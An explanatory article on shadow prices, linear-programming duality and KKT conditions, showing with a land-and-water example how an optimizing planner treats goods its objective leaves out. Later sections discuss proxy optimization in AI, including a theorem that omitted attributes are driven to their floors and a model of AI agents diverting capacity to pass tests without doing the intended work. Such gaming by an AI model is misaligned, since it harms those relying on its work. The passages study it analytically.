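# Shadow prices and the value an optimizing planner puts on goods its objective leaves out

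## What is a shadow price, and how does an optimizer arrive at one?

A shadow price is the value of one more unit of a scarce resource to someone who is already making the best use of the supply. More exactly, it is the amount by which the best attainable result improves when a limit on the plan is loosened by one small unit. Shadow prices are part of economics and mathematical optimization, and firms, engineers and governments use them to divide land, fuel, machine time or money among competing uses. A resource can have a shadow price even if nobody buys or sells it, because the price is calculated from the plan.

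Here, a planner is any person, institution or computer program that chooses how to use resources by maximizing some quantity, called its objective, such as profit for a firm or tonnes of output for a ministry. A constraint is a limit the plan must respect, such as the number of hectares available. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich attached shadow prices to production plans in 1939, and the economist Tjalling Koopmans and others later developed the theory in the West without knowing of his work.

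Shadow prices measure worth only in terms of the planner's own objective, which matters well outside economics. If people value something that the objective leaves out, the planner has no reason to keep it for its own sake, and may give it up whenever doing so frees resources for something the objective includes. How often that happens and how much harm it does depend on details of the optimization, starting with where the prices come from.

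### Land, water, grain and computing

Suppose a planner has 100 units of land and 180 units of water, and two uses for them. A unit of grain takes 1 unit of land and 1 of water, and adds 2 to the objective. A unit of computing (a data centre needs a site and a good deal of cooling water) takes 1 unit of land and 3 of water, and adds 3. Writing g for the amount of grain and c for the amount of computing, the planner's problem is to

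maximize 2g + 3c, subject to g + c ≤ 100 (land), g + 3c ≤ 180 (water), and g, c ≥ 0.

A plan is a choice of g and c. If the planner grows only grain, the land runs out at 100 units of grain, which is worth 200 and leaves 80 units of water unused. If the planner does only computing, the water runs out at 60 units of computing, which is worth 180 and leaves 40 units of land unused. A mixture can use up both land and water, in which case g + c = 100 and g + 3c = 180. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 2c = 80, so the plan is 40 units of computing and 60 of grain, worth 2 × 60 + 3 × 40 = 240.

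No plan does better. This is a linear program, a problem in which inputs and values all grow in proportion to the amounts produced, so at least one best plan lies at a corner of the set of possible plans. The corners here are producing nothing, only grain, only computing, or the mixture. At the mixture both constraints are binding, meaning the plan uses them fully. A constraint with something left over is slack, as water was in the all-grain plan.

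The direct way to find the shadow prices is to change one limit at a time and solve again.

| Land | Water | Best plan | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 180 | 60 grain, 40 computing | 240 |
| 100 | 181 | 59.5 grain, 40.5 computing | 240.5 |
| 101 | 180 | 61.5 grain, 39.5 computing | 241.5 |

So a unit of water has a shadow price of 0.5, and a unit of land has a shadow price of 1.5. Computing needs land as well as water, and there is no spare land, so to use an extra unit of water the planner moves half a unit of land from grain to computing. That loses 1 in grain and gains 1.5 in computing, for a net gain of 0.5. With an extra unit of land, the planner grows 1.5 more units of grain, worth 3, and cuts computing by half a unit, which loses 1.5, for a net gain of 1.5.

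The shadow price of water is the gain from the last unit, after everything else in the plan has adjusted. Here it is well below the average value per unit, which is 240 divided by 180, or about 1.33. A planner who bought water at that average would lose on the purchase.

### The same problem in terms of prices

At these prices the planner's whole stock of land and water is worth 100 × 1.5 + 180 × 0.5 = 240, exactly the value of the best plan. *Linear Programming Notes VI*, a set of university lecture notes, explains this with a story about a buyer. Someone offers to take over the planner's entire stock, at a price p for each unit of land and q for each unit of water. The planner will sell only if the offer is at least as good as using the resources. The land and water in a unit of grain must therefore fetch at least 2, and those in a unit of computing at least 3. The buyer, who wants to spend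 as little as possible, has to

minimize 100p + 180q, subject to p + q ≥ 2, p + 3q ≥ 3, and p, q ≥ 0.

This is the dual of the planner's problem, which is called the primal. The limits of 100 and 180 now multiply the prices in the bill to be minimized, and the values of 2 and 3 are now limits. A buyer who paid only for land would have to offer 3 a unit, for a bill of 300, and one who paid only for water would have to offer 2 a unit, for a bill of 360. The cheapest offer meets both conditions exactly. Subtracting one equation from the other gives 2q = 1, so q = 0.5, p = 1.5 and the bill is 240. These values of p and q are the shadow prices, and the buyer has found them without trying out any change in the limits.

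One half of the reason why the two totals agree takes a single line. For any plan within the limits, and any prices that the planner would accept,

2g + 3c ≤ (p + q)g + (p + 3q)c = p(g + c) + q(g + 3c) ≤ 100p + 180q.

The first step holds because acceptable prices cover the value of each product, and the last because the plan stays within its land and water. So no plan is worth more than any acceptable bill, which mathematicians call weak duality. If a plan's value equals an acceptable bill, no other plan can be worth more and no other acceptable bill can be lower. *Linear programming* (2026), lecture notes from the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago (TTIC), treats such prices as a certificate. Multiplying the land limit by 1.5 and the water limit by 0.5, then adding the two, gives 2g + 3c ≤ 240. Anyone can check that proof without knowing how the planner found the plan.

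The harder half is strong duality: in a linear program the gap between the best plan and the cheapest bill always closes. To state it generally, let x be the list of activity levels, v the value of a unit of each activity, A the table of how much of each resource each activity needs, b the list of limits, and y the list of prices. The two problems are then

primal: maximize v·x subject to Ax ≤ b, x ≥ 0;

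dual: minimize b·y subject to yA ≥ v, y ≥ 0.

If the primal has a best plan x⋆, then the dual has a best price list y⋆, and v·x⋆ = b·y⋆. The following proof adapts the one in the TTIC notes to a maximization problem. Requiring a value slightly above the best attainable one makes the planner's inequalities contradict each other. By Farkas's lemma, a theorem on linear inequalities, there are then non-negative weights that combine them into a single false inequality. After rescaling, the weights on the resource limits are acceptable prices, with a bill below the required value. The required value can be arbitrarily close to the best attainable one, and no acceptable bill can be lower than the best attainable value, so the lowest acceptable bill equals that value.

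When they meet, both inequality signs in the one-line argument become equality signs. The gap between bill and value is a sum of pieces, none of them negative: for each resource, its price times the amount unused, and for each activity, its level times the shortfall of its value below the cost of its inputs. A sum of such pieces can be zero only if every piece is zero:

yᵢ⋆ (bᵢ − (Ax⋆)ᵢ) = 0 for every resource i,

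xⱼ⋆ ((y⋆A)ⱼ − vⱼ) = 0 for every activity j.

Complementary slackness means that a resource with some left over has a price of zero, and that the planner leaves alone any activity whose inputs are worth more than its product. If the planner's water rises to 320 units, the best plan is to put all 100 units of land into computing, which uses 300 units of water and leaves 20. The price of water is then zero and the price of land is 3. Grain would still bring in 2, but it would occupy land worth 3, so the planner grows none.

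A good's opportunity cost is the value, at shadow prices, of the resources used to make it. With the original 180 units of water, the opportunity cost is 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 for a unit of grain and 1.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 3 for a unit of computing. Each good is worth just what its inputs could earn elsewhere. In his Nobel lecture, *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses*, Koopmans (1975) gave the general pattern as four rules: every process in use makes zero profit, no available process makes a positive profit, a good used below its limit has a zero price, and no price is negative.

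### Beyond proportional problems

Many real plans have diminishing returns somewhere, and then the proportional model no longer fits. The general problem is to choose a plan x that maximizes an objective f(x) while its use of each resource, hᵢ(x), stays within a limit bᵢ. The standard tool is the Lagrangian, named after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange:

L(x, λ) = f(x) − Σ λᵢ (hᵢ(x) − bᵢ).

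It replaces each hard limit with a charge. The planner pays λᵢ for every unit of resource i above the limit, and earns λᵢ for every unit below it. The number λᵢ is the multiplier of the constraint. With multipliers of 1.5 for land and 0.5 for water, the Lagrangian of the example is

2g + 3c − 1.5(g + c − 100) − 0.5(g + 3c − 180) = 240,

whatever g and c are, because the charge on the inputs cancels the value of every unit of grain and computing. A planner facing these charges has nothing to gain by exceeding the limits. Equally, such a planner has no reason to pick 60 and 40 over any other amounts, and needs the limits themselves to settle the plan. That indifference is peculiar to linear problems. With strictly diminishing returns, the right charges normally single out one plan.

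The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, or KKT conditions, describe a plan x⋆ and a set of multipliers that fit together. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, state them for a minimum. With the signs changed for a maximum, they are:

1. The plan respects its limits: hᵢ(x⋆) ≤ bᵢ for every i.
2. No multiplier is negative: λᵢ ≥ 0.
3. Complementary slackness holds: λᵢ (hᵢ(x⋆) − bᵢ) = 0.
4. Marginal gains equal marginal charges: ∇f(x⋆) = Σ λᵢ ∇hᵢ(x⋆).

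The symbol ∇ stands for the list of rates of change with respect to each part of the plan. Under the fourth condition, a small increase in any activity adds to the objective exactly what it costs in resources at the prices λ. In the example this is just the pair of equations 2 = p + q and 3 = p + 3q. (The rule that an activity cannot fall below zero counts as one more constraint, with a multiplier of its own. Here both activities are above zero, so those multipliers vanish.)

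In a convex problem, which for a maximum means roughly that returns never increase with scale, any plan that satisfies the conditions is a best plan. The converse, that every best plan has multipliers, needs a further assumption. The usual one is Slater's condition, which holds if some plan stays strictly inside every limit. Linear limits do not need this strict margin, so the question did not arise for land and water.

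A problem adapted from TTIC's *Lagrange Multipliers and KKT* (2026) shows what can go wrong otherwise. The goal is to maximize x subject to x² ≤ 0. Only x = 0 satisfies the constraint, so it is the best choice. Loosening the limit to x² ≤ u raises the best value to √u, which rises infinitely steeply at u = 0. For small enough u, the gain per unit of slack exceeds any finite price, so no multiplier exists. In practice, a more common problem is economies of scale, which make a problem non-convex. Koopmans called economies of scale the most conspicuous limitation of the approach.

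Where multipliers do exist, the link to the shadow price is a result known as the envelope theorem. Let V(b) be the best value attainable with limits b, the value function of the problem. Then, wherever V has a derivative,

∂V/∂bᵢ = λᵢ.

*Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality*, a chapter of lecture notes, derives this by writing the best value as the Lagrangian at the best plan. The two are equal because complementary slackness makes every constraint term zero there. When one limit, bᵢ, rises a little, the best plan may shift, but this has no first-order effect because the Lagrangian is flat with respect to the plan at that point. Any shift in the multipliers has no first-order effect either, because each one multiplies an unused amount that is zero if the constraint binds, and the multiplier stays at zero if the constraint is slack. The only remaining effect comes from the term where bᵢ itself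 appears in the Lagrangian, and its coefficient there is λᵢ.

With the multiplier, one can value a change in a limit without working out the new plan. The table above traced how an extra unit of water moved half a unit of land from grain to computing, but someone who already had the multiplier of 0.5 could have skipped that step. Milgrom and Segal (2002), in *Envelope Theorems for Arbitrary Choice Sets*, showed that the traditional envelope formula holds wherever the value function has a derivative, even when the set of choices has none of the convex or topological structure that earlier versions assumed. Applying such a formula to a resource limit still requires a multiplier, so the conditions in the last few paragraphs still apply.

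A derivative describes small changes only. For the example, the whole value function is easy to write down. With land L and water W,

V(L, W) = the smallest of 1.5L + 0.5W, 3L and 2W.

Each of the three expressions comes from one corner of the buyer's problem. With land at 100, the price of water is 0.5 as long as the supply lies between 100 and 300 units. Below 100, water is the only scarce input, the planner grows only grain, and an extra unit of water is worth 2. Above 300, an extra unit is worth nothing. At exactly 300, the value function has a kink. Losing a unit lowers the optimal value by 0.5, gaining one leaves it unchanged, and every number from 0 to 0.5 is a valid multiplier. MOSEK's *Sensitivity Analysis*, the documentation of a commercial solver, therefore pairs a shadow price with an interval over which it applies.

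Outside that interval the price still gives a bound. Boyd and Vandenberghe show that when strong duality holds, the gain from loosening a limit by any amount is at most the multiplier times that amount. Adding 200 units of water to the original 180 could thus bring at most 100. The actual gain is 60, because the last 80 units find no use. (Multipliers can mislead an outside observer in other ways as well, when a plan is not really optimal or when several price lists fit it.)

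### Prices that nobody has to calculate

The planner in the example could have found the plan of 60 and 40 without knowing about duality, by trial and error, by copying a neighbour, or by running a program that kept making small changes as long as they helped. The prices exist however the planner found the plan, and an observer who knows the plan, the technology and the objective can recover them. Because the planner produces both goods, complementary slackness gives p + q = 2 and p + 3q = 3, which have only one solution. *Linear Programming Notes VI* uses the same procedure to obtain dual prices from a known plan and to test whether a guess is optimal.

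A plan of 80 units of grain and 20 of computing fails this test. It uses all the land but only 140 units of water, so the price of water would have to be zero. Grain would then require a land price of 2 and computing a land price of 3, so no set of prices is consistent with the plan, which is worth only 220. In a linear program, a plan has a consistent set of prices if and only if it is optimal.

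When people say that an optimizer "puts a price" on water, they mean that a planner who has reached the best plan would do better by buying another unit of water at any price below 0.5 or selling one at any price above it. The planner need not think of this price or store it. Ordinary software does compute such prices, since the simplex method, the classic procedure for linear programs, solves the primal and the dual together. The theorem would still hold for a planner who used neither software nor arithmetic, provided the plan was the best one, not just a good one, and the problem met the regularity conditions.

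The prices depend on the objective as well as on the resources. Suppose that computing adds 4 to the objective instead of 3. The best plan is still 60 and 40, so an observer who saw only how much land and water were used would notice no change. But the price equations are now p + q = 2 and p + 3q = 4, and both prices are 1. The price of water has doubled and the price of land has fallen by a third. For small trades, the planner would have given up to 3 units of water for a unit of land before the change, but would give at most 1 after it.

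If computing adds 7, the plan changes as well. The planner stops producing grain, produces 60 units of computing and leaves 40 units of land idle. The price of water rises to 7/3, and the price of land drops to zero because land no longer limits the objective. The soil is still as fertile, and whoever lives on it or walks across it values it as much as before. Even in the original problem, the objective had no term for land or water. Their prices of 1.5 and 0.5 came entirely from their use in making grain and computing.

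The size of a shadow price means little on its own, because it is measured in units of the objective per unit of the resource. If a planner multiplied every value in its objective by ten, every shadow price would rise tenfold but the plan would stay the same. Choosing among uses depends on the ratios between prices.

### The cost-benefit analyst's shadow price

Economists who evaluate public projects use the same term for something else. A cost-benefit analyst adds up a project's benefits and costs to society, but many of these have no market price, or one that is a poor guide to their value. According to the textbook chapter *A Social Perspective to CBA*, when a market fails, for instance because a factory's pollution harms people who have no part in its sales, the analyst has to identify a price, called the shadow price, that reflects the true value of the good.

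Such numbers usually come from estimation. *Shadow Prices*, Atkinson's encyclopedia entry on both senses of the term, describes several methods. One compares the prices of many houses or cars with different features to infer what buyers pay for a feature that nobody sells separately. Researchers have used related methods to estimate the value of a human life. The results depend on the data and the statistical model, so competent analysts can disagree about them. The objective, the technology and the limits fully determine the optimizer's shadow price, except at a kink.

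Both senses of the term measure how much an objective changes when a quantity changes. In *The theory of cost-benefit analysis*, Dreze and Stern (1987) define the shadow price of a good as the marginal effect on social welfare of one more unit supplied by the public sector. If a planner maximized social welfare, and the model of the economy were complete, the analyst's shadow price and the optimizer's would be the same. With any narrower objective, they can differ widely. Suppose a unit of water left in the river is worth 4 to the households downstream, in the same units as the planner's objective. The analyst's shadow price of water is then at least 4, but the planner's is still 0.5 because the households appear in neither its objective nor its constraints. The planner therefore goes on using all 180 units.

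## What value does a planner put on a good its objective leaves out?

A good that the objective leaves out has a direct weight of zero, meaning that one more unit adds nothing to the objective for its own sake, apart from any use as an input. The good can still have a positive price. River water, for example, has a price of 0.5 even though the objective has no term for it, so the common short answer that the planner prices such a good at zero is at best half right. The price of the resources in a good is separate from the good's direct weight and can be high even when that weight is zero.

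In *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, McAllester (2026) applies Kantorovich's theory to an imagined economy in which no human takes part in production and the goal is to maximize consumption weighted by market prices. His notation separates the price pᵢ that consumers pay for commodity i from its shadow price λᵢ, which comes from the optimization. Car engines that no consumer buys separately have pᵢ = 0 by convention but can have a positive λᵢ. The optimum again satisfies the zero-profit rule, with p + λ as the prices.

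The same convention sets pᵢ = 0 for a commodity that consumers would buy if anyone offered it. McAllester points out that a plan can therefore meet his optimality condition even though selling such a commodity would improve the result. So a direct weight of zero may mean only that nobody has asked people whether they want the good.

An omitted good is something that people value but that the objective gives no direct weight. How a planner treats it depends on how it is connected to the planner's constraints, and there are four cases.

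### Omitted, but made of scarce resources: a wetland

Suppose that 20 of the planner's 100 units of land are wetland, and that each unit of wetland holds 1 unit of land and 1 of water. People value the birds and the walks there, but the objective has no term for either. Writing w for the amount of wetland left standing, the planner's problem becomes

maximize 2g + 3c + 0w, subject to g + c + w ≤ 100, g + 3c + w ≤ 180, w ≤ 20, and g, c, w ≥ 0.

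If the planner keeps all 20 units of wetland, it has 80 units of land and 160 of water for other purposes. Its best plan is then 40 units of grain and 40 of computing, worth 200. Clearing the wetland restores the original plan, worth 240. All of the gain comes from grain, because a unit of grain needs exactly the land and water that a unit of wetland holds.

The shadow prices give the same answer without a new plan. Keeping a unit of wetland costs 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 and earns 0. In general, if a good has direct weight v and each unit ties up aᵢ units of resource i, then keeping one more unit changes the planner's best value by

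v − Σ yᵢaᵢ,

where the yᵢ are the shadow prices. Linear programmers call this number the reduced cost. It is zero for grain and computing, and −2 for the wetland.

Calling the wetland "priced at zero" obscures the value of −2 that the planner puts on each standing unit. If the planner put no value on the wetland or anything in it, it would have no motive to touch it, but this planner would pay a contractor up to 2 a unit to drain it. The motive grows with demand for the ingredients. When computing adds 7 instead of 3, the price of water rises to 7/3, the price of land falls to zero, and the value of a standing unit of wetland becomes −7/3.

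Clearing the wetland can be the right choice. If each unit of wetland is worth 1 to people, measured on the same scale as the objective, a planner who knew this would clear it too. If each unit is worth 3, the planner gives up 60 to gain 40.

### Unmodelled: a lake that receives salt

The wetland at least appears in the constraints, through its land and water. Now suppose that cooling the computers puts 1 unit of salt into a lake for each unit of computing. The lake appears in neither the objective nor the constraints, which makes it an unmodelled good. The planner gains nothing from the lake's decline. It also has no shadow price for the lake, not even zero, because a shadow price belongs to a constraint and no constraint includes the lake.

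If each unit of salt does harm worth 1.5, a unit of computing is really worth 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, which is less than a unit of grain.

| Plan | Value by the planner's objective | Harm from salt | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 grain, 40 computing | 240 | 60 | 180 |
| 100 grain, no computing | 200 | 0 | 200 |

The all-grain plan is the best one once the harm is counted. It leaves 80 units of water unused, so the correct price of water is 0 and the correct price of land is 2. The planner instead prices water at 0.5 and land at 1.5, even though it knows exactly how much land and water it has and how much each activity needs.

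The error matters in practice to anyone who supplies this planner. The planner counts an extra unit of water as a gain of 0.5, but the water also brings half a unit more salt, which does harm worth 0.75, so the true result is a loss of 0.25. It counts an extra unit of land as a gain of 1.5, but the true gain is 2.25 because the land also reduces salt by half a unit.

The planner's prices can be wrong even when its plan is the best one. If the harm is smaller, at 0.5 per unit of salt, the plan of 60 and 40 is still the best, but computing is worth 2.5. The correct price of water is then 0.25, half the planner's price.

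An adviser also cannot repair the damage by correcting one price at a time. Suppose the harm is again 1.5, and the adviser correctly tells the planner to price water at zero but leaves land at 1.5. Computing then appears to earn a profit of 1.5 a unit and grain only 0.5, so the planner has more reason than before to choose computing. If the adviser also corrects the price of land, to 2, grain breaks even but computing still appears to earn 1 a unit. An adviser who could change only these two prices would have to raise the price of water above 0.5 instead of lowering it. At 1.4 for land and 0.6 for water, for example, grain breaks even and computing loses 0.2 a unit.

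Warr (1974), in *The Economics of Shadow Pricing*, similarly criticized economists who advised on public projects in poor countries. Some of them estimated what the price of labour, capital or foreign currency would be if the government dropped the policy distorting that one market. Warr objected that each estimate took the distortions in all the other markets as given, so the estimates contradicted each other. He also argued that evaluators should look for the prices that work best given the distortions they cannot remove, which may differ from the prices of an ideal economy. The salt example supports both points, as well as his warning that moving a price in what seems the right direction can make things worse.

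### Modelled and abundant: spare water

A price of zero is sometimes correct, as it is for water when the all-grain plan leaves 80 units unused. If the supply fell below 100 units, the price would jump to 2, and the planner would respond because it keeps track of water, whereas it would not respond to any change in the lake, however severe. From outside, the two cases can look alike for a long time, because the planner lets spare water run off as freely as it lets salt run into the lake.

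According to *Shadow Prices*, economists assume that goods and time are scarce, and therefore that their shadow prices are never zero. This is reasonable for a household, because it can nearly always use another hour or another pound. The assumption is unreliable for a planner with a narrow objective, because the planner may have no use for some of what it controls.

Abundance also gives weak protection to anything else that depends on the resource. If the spare water flows down to households that value it, they receive it only because the planner has no other use for it. A new crop or a new kind of cooling could create such a use and end their supply, with no change in how the planner's objective treats the households.

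### Omitted, but useful: pollinators

A planner may still preserve some of a good that has no direct weight if it needs that good. Suppose the grain is buckwheat, which relies on insects for pollination, and the insects live in meadows. Each unit of meadow, like each unit of wetland, holds 1 unit of land and 1 of water. The crop yields half as much with fewer than 5 units of meadow, and having more than 5 makes no difference.

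Without any meadow, a unit of land under grain adds 1 to the objective, and the planner can reach at most 180. With 5 units of meadow, it has 95 units of land and 175 of water left, enough for 55 units of grain and 40 of computing, worth 230 in total. The planner keeps these 5 units but ploughs up a sixth, which would use land and water worth 2 and add nothing to the objective. It has no reason to keep the sixth unit even if people love the butterflies there as much as those in the fifth. In practice, the benefit to the crop would probably taper off gradually, and the planner would stop adding meadow once another unit added less than 2 worth of grain.

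This protection lasts only while the crop needs insects. If a seed company offered a variety that gave the same yield without them, the planner would plough up the remaining 5 units of meadow and gain 10, leaving the meadow in the same position as the wetland.

Real pollinators are likely to do worse than those in the example, where one planner owns every field. Dasgupta (2021), in *The Economics of Biodiversity*, counts pollination among nature's "regulating and maintenance services", along with flood control and soil renewal. Private companies mostly cannot limit the benefits of these services to people who pay for them. Dasgupta argues that companies therefore invest mainly in the parts of nature that directly supply products they can sell, such as farms and plantations, and that this has eroded the other services. A farmer whose meadow supports insects that also pollinate the neighbours'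 crops gets only part of the meadow's benefit, and so has reason to keep less meadow than a single owner of all the fields would.

### Externalities and missing markets

The harm to the lake is close to what economists call an externality, which Dasgupta describes as the unaccounted consequences of our actions for others. Berta (2017), in *On the definition of externality as a missing market*, traces attempts to define the idea precisely, from James Meade's 1952 "unpaid factors" in production to Kenneth Arrow's work at the end of the 1960s. Arrow's version, which became standard in the theory of competitive markets, treats an externality as a missing market.

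Arrow (1969), in *The Organization of Economic Activity*, began with an economy in which one person's consumption can affect everyone else. He treated each such effect as a commodity in its own right. When person i consumes a unit of commodity k, this produces a separate output for every person j whom it affects, with a price Pⱼᵢₖ that is negative if the effect is harmful. Apart from corner cases, an efficient allocation must satisfy

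Σⱼ Pⱼᵢₖ = qₖ,

where qₖ is the price of commodity k itself. In other words, the price must equal the total worth of the consumption to everyone it touches.

The same addition works for the lake. Suppose 15 households live beside it and each unit of salt costs each of them 0.1. A unit of computing is then worth 3 − 15 × 0.1 = 1.5 in total. Arrow showed that if every one of these effects had a competitive market, the usual theory would apply in full, including its conclusion that competition leads to an efficient result. If the markets do not exist, the buyer has a shadow price and the seller receives zero. Here the households would together pay 1.5 to keep a unit of salt out of the lake, but the planner would receive nothing for keeping it out. An unmodelled good has a price of zero in the sense that the planner pays or earns nothing for it, whatever it is worth to other people.

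Arrow gave two main reasons why such markets are missing. One is that a seller often cannot exclude people who do not pay. A lake, for example, is clean for all 15 households or for none. The other is that each of these commodities has just one buyer and one seller, so there is no competition to settle the price. He also described markets where no trade takes place because the most anyone would pay is below the least anyone would accept, and added that the lack of trade alone is no sign of inefficiency. The wetland is such a case if people value it at 1 a unit, since keeping it costs 2.

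Many natural goods have an effective price below zero because governments subsidize their use. Dasgupta estimates these subsidies at about 4 to 6 trillion dollars a year, or 5 to 7 per cent of the world's output. He also observes that people use the high seas for transport, fishing and waste disposal without charge.

The comparison fits the wetland less well. Berta notes that Arrow's definition leaves open whether an externality has to be unintended, and that some later economists wanted to reserve the word for accidental side effects. Under that narrower definition, the salt in the lake would count because it is a side effect of cooling, but the loss of the wetland would not, because the planner clears it on purpose to get the land and water.

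A more important difference is that an externality needs at least two parties, one who acts and another who bears the consequences. A planner can also leave out something its own employer values. For example, a landowner who lives alone beside the wetland and loves it might hire a planner to maximize 2g + 3c. The planner would still drain the wetland, even though there is no neighbour to compensate and no missing market between people.

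In *Post-AGI Economies*, Perrier (2026) separates these two problems in a theoretical model of markets where AI systems make some of the choices. In the first, a delegate acts for someone (the principal) but maximizes an objective U that differs from the principal's welfare W. In the second, an action affects someone else through a channel that no price, right or rule covers. Perrier suggests audits, liability and disclosure of the delegate's reward model for the first problem, and taxes, liability or regulation for the second.

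For the delegate, Perrier also derives a limit on the loss. Let D = U − W be the amount by which the delegate overvalues a plan, z the plan it chooses, and z⋆ the plan that is best for the principal. Because the delegate prefers z, U(z) is at least U(z⋆), and it follows that

W(z⋆) − W(z) ≤ D(z) − D(z⋆).

If the landowner also owns the lake and bears all the harm from the salt, D is that harm, or 1.5c. D is 60 for the planner's choice and 0 for the all-grain plan, so the loss can be at most 60, and it is actually 20. The limit makes sense only if one can measure U and W on a common scale, which is easy in an example but hard for a real lake.

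*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) combines both problems in an economic model. Firms hand computing capacity to AI agents that value both the firm's profit and a proxy score, such as passing a test without doing the intended work. Diverting more capacity to the score makes a loss that destroys part of the economy's output more likely, but the loss does not reduce an agent's score. Investors allow for the possible loss, but each takes its probability as given and so ignores the extra risk that their own investment creates for others.

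Prices partly protect the firms. Capacity that an agent diverts to its score earns no profit, and as diversion spreads, wages fall and the remaining useful work becomes more profitable. But this opportunity cost restrains the agents only because profit is part of their objective. The wetland contributes to nothing in its planner's objective, so higher prices for its land and water give the planner more reason to clear it. Pinter's results are more reliable on the direction of these effects than on their size, because the model is highly simplified and its illustrative parameter values are estimates from AI models.

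Goods can lack prices in planned economies as well as in market economies. Dasgupta told a UK parliamentary committee that socialist countries had also destroyed their nature, and that the cause was the signals people receive, not capitalism as such. The Aral Sea, for example, shrank as Soviet planners diverted its rivers to grow cotton.

### A test for any good

To find out which case applies to a good with no direct weight in the objective, we can imagine removing one unit of it (or, for the lake, adding one unit of salt). The planner then finds its best plan again, and we compare the new value of its objective with the old one.

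If removing one unit of a good raises the best value the planner can achieve, the good ties up resources worth more to the planner than what it contributes, and the planner has a reason to get rid of it. If the value falls, the planner needs the good and will keep that unit, as with land and water when they are scarce. If the value stays the same and the good appears in the constraints, directly or through the resources it holds, the good is abundant, and its price of zero is correct as far as the objective goes. If the good doesn't appear in the constraints at all, it is unmodelled, and the planner's figures contain no information about what it is worth.

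| Good | Change in the planner's best value | In the constraints? | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A unit of wetland | +2 | Yes | Omitted, made of scarce resources |
| A unit of clean lake | 0 | No | Unmodelled |
| A unit of spare water in the all-grain plan | 0 | Yes | Modelled and abundant |
| The fifth unit of meadow | −50 | Yes | Omitted, but useful |

The test applies to one unit at a time, so the same good can fall into more than one case. Removing the fifth unit of meadow lowers the planner's best value from 230 to 180, but removing a sixth would raise it by 2.

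## When does the planner use an omitted good up?

The planner in the example clears all 20 units of wetland but puts only 40 units of salt into the lake, even though nothing in its objective or constraints protects the lake. So an omitted good may be used up entirely or only partly damaged.

Stuart Russell, co-author of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, was concerned about systems that make very good decisions in pursuit of an objective that misses part of what people want. In a widely quoted reply to *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), an essay on the website Edge, he wrote that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may find the result highly undesirable.

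In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth treats this remark as the intuition behind a theorem by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. The theorem replaces Russell's "often" with definite conditions.

### The exchange argument

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by the levels of L attributes, where sᵢ is the level of attribute i. People's utility U(s) and a cost function C(s) both rise with every attribute. A state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, so the attributes compete for resources. Each attribute i cannot fall below a floor bᵢ.

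In the model, people cannot change the world themselves. They give a planner (a robot in the paper) a proxy for U, Ũ, which depends on only J of the L attributes. The proxy is continuous and strictly increasing in each attribute it includes. The planner may take any route through feasible states, as long as Ũ eventually approaches its highest attainable value.

The paper's example is a system that recommends posts or videos. Its designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity, and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so they include only revenue and engagement quality in the system's objective. The cost function is the sum of the squares of the four attributes, minus 100, and represents the limits on users' attention and screen space.

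Theorem 1 states that if the process converges to some state s⋆, every omitted attribute is at its floor there. The proof supposes the opposite, that an omitted attribute k ends above its floor, and then makes an exchange:

1. Lower attribute k by a small amount. Since C rises strictly with every attribute, the cost falls and leaves some slack.
2. Use the slack to raise a listed attribute j. Since C is continuous, there is room for at least a small increase.
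3. The new state is feasible, and Ũ is higher there, because it rises with j and does not depend on k.

But the planner had already reached the highest attainable value of Ũ, so no better state exists, and attribute k must have been at its floor.

The land and water example has two limits, but they can be combined into a single cost function, the larger of g + c + w − 100 and g + 3c + w − 180. This function is zero or less exactly when the plan stays within both limits, and it rises with grain, computing and wetland. The exchange here is a unit of wetland for a unit of grain.

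The proof does not depend on U. As Neth observes, only the proxy has to rise with the listed attributes, so the theorem also covers measures that nobody values for their own sake. In his example, an academic department maximizes its number of publications. Time is limited, so its members stop spending any on making papers significant or original, and send journals variations of the same paper. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the theorem unsurprising and add that the end state may not be bad.

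### The price of a floor

If the functions have derivatives and the problem meets the regularity conditions for multipliers, the KKT conditions lead to the same result and also put a number on it. The planner's problem is to

maximize Ũ(s) subject to C(s) ≤ 0 and sᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every attribute i.

With a multiplier λ for the cost limit and a multiplier μᵢ for each floor, the Lagrangian is

Ũ(s) − λC(s) + Σ μᵢ(sᵢ − bᵢ).

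At the best plan, its rate of change with respect to every attribute is zero. For a listed attribute j and an omitted attribute k, that gives

∂Ũ/∂sⱼ + μⱼ = λ ∂C/∂sⱼ,

μₖ = λ ∂C/∂sₖ.

The second equation has no term in Ũ because the proxy does not depend on attribute k. The left side of the first equation is positive, so λ must be positive. If a small increase in attribute k uses resources, ∂C/∂sₖ is also positive, and so is μₖ. By complementary slackness, a constraint with a positive multiplier binds, so sₖ = bₖ.

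The shadow price of the floor, μₖ, is the planner's gain per unit from lowering the floor slightly. It equals the value, at the planner's own prices, of the resources that one unit of the good ties up. For the wetland, this is 2 per unit, even though the wetland has no direct weight in the objective. If a law required the planner to keep 5 units of wetland, the planner would keep exactly 5, reach 230 instead of 240, and gain 2 for each unit by which the law was relaxed.

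For the recommender, suppose the designers count revenue and engagement quality equally, and neither diversity nor well-being can fall below 1. The two omitted attributes then take up 2 of the 100 units of cost. The planner divides the other 98 equally between the two listed attributes, which puts each at 7. At that level, a small increase in revenue costs 14 times its size, so λ is 1/14. A small increase in diversity from 1 costs twice its size, so the shadow price of its floor is 2/14, or 1/7.

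If the floors were at zero instead, the resources needed per unit of added diversity would fall to zero as diversity approached zero, and the floor would have a shadow price of zero. By the exchange argument, the planner would still reduce diversity to zero, because giving up any positive amount frees some resources, but it would gain almost nothing from the last part of the reduction.

The same equations describe the plan that is best for people, with U in place of Ũ. If every attribute is above its floor in that plan, all the μᵢ are zero, and

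(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ) = λ for every attribute i.

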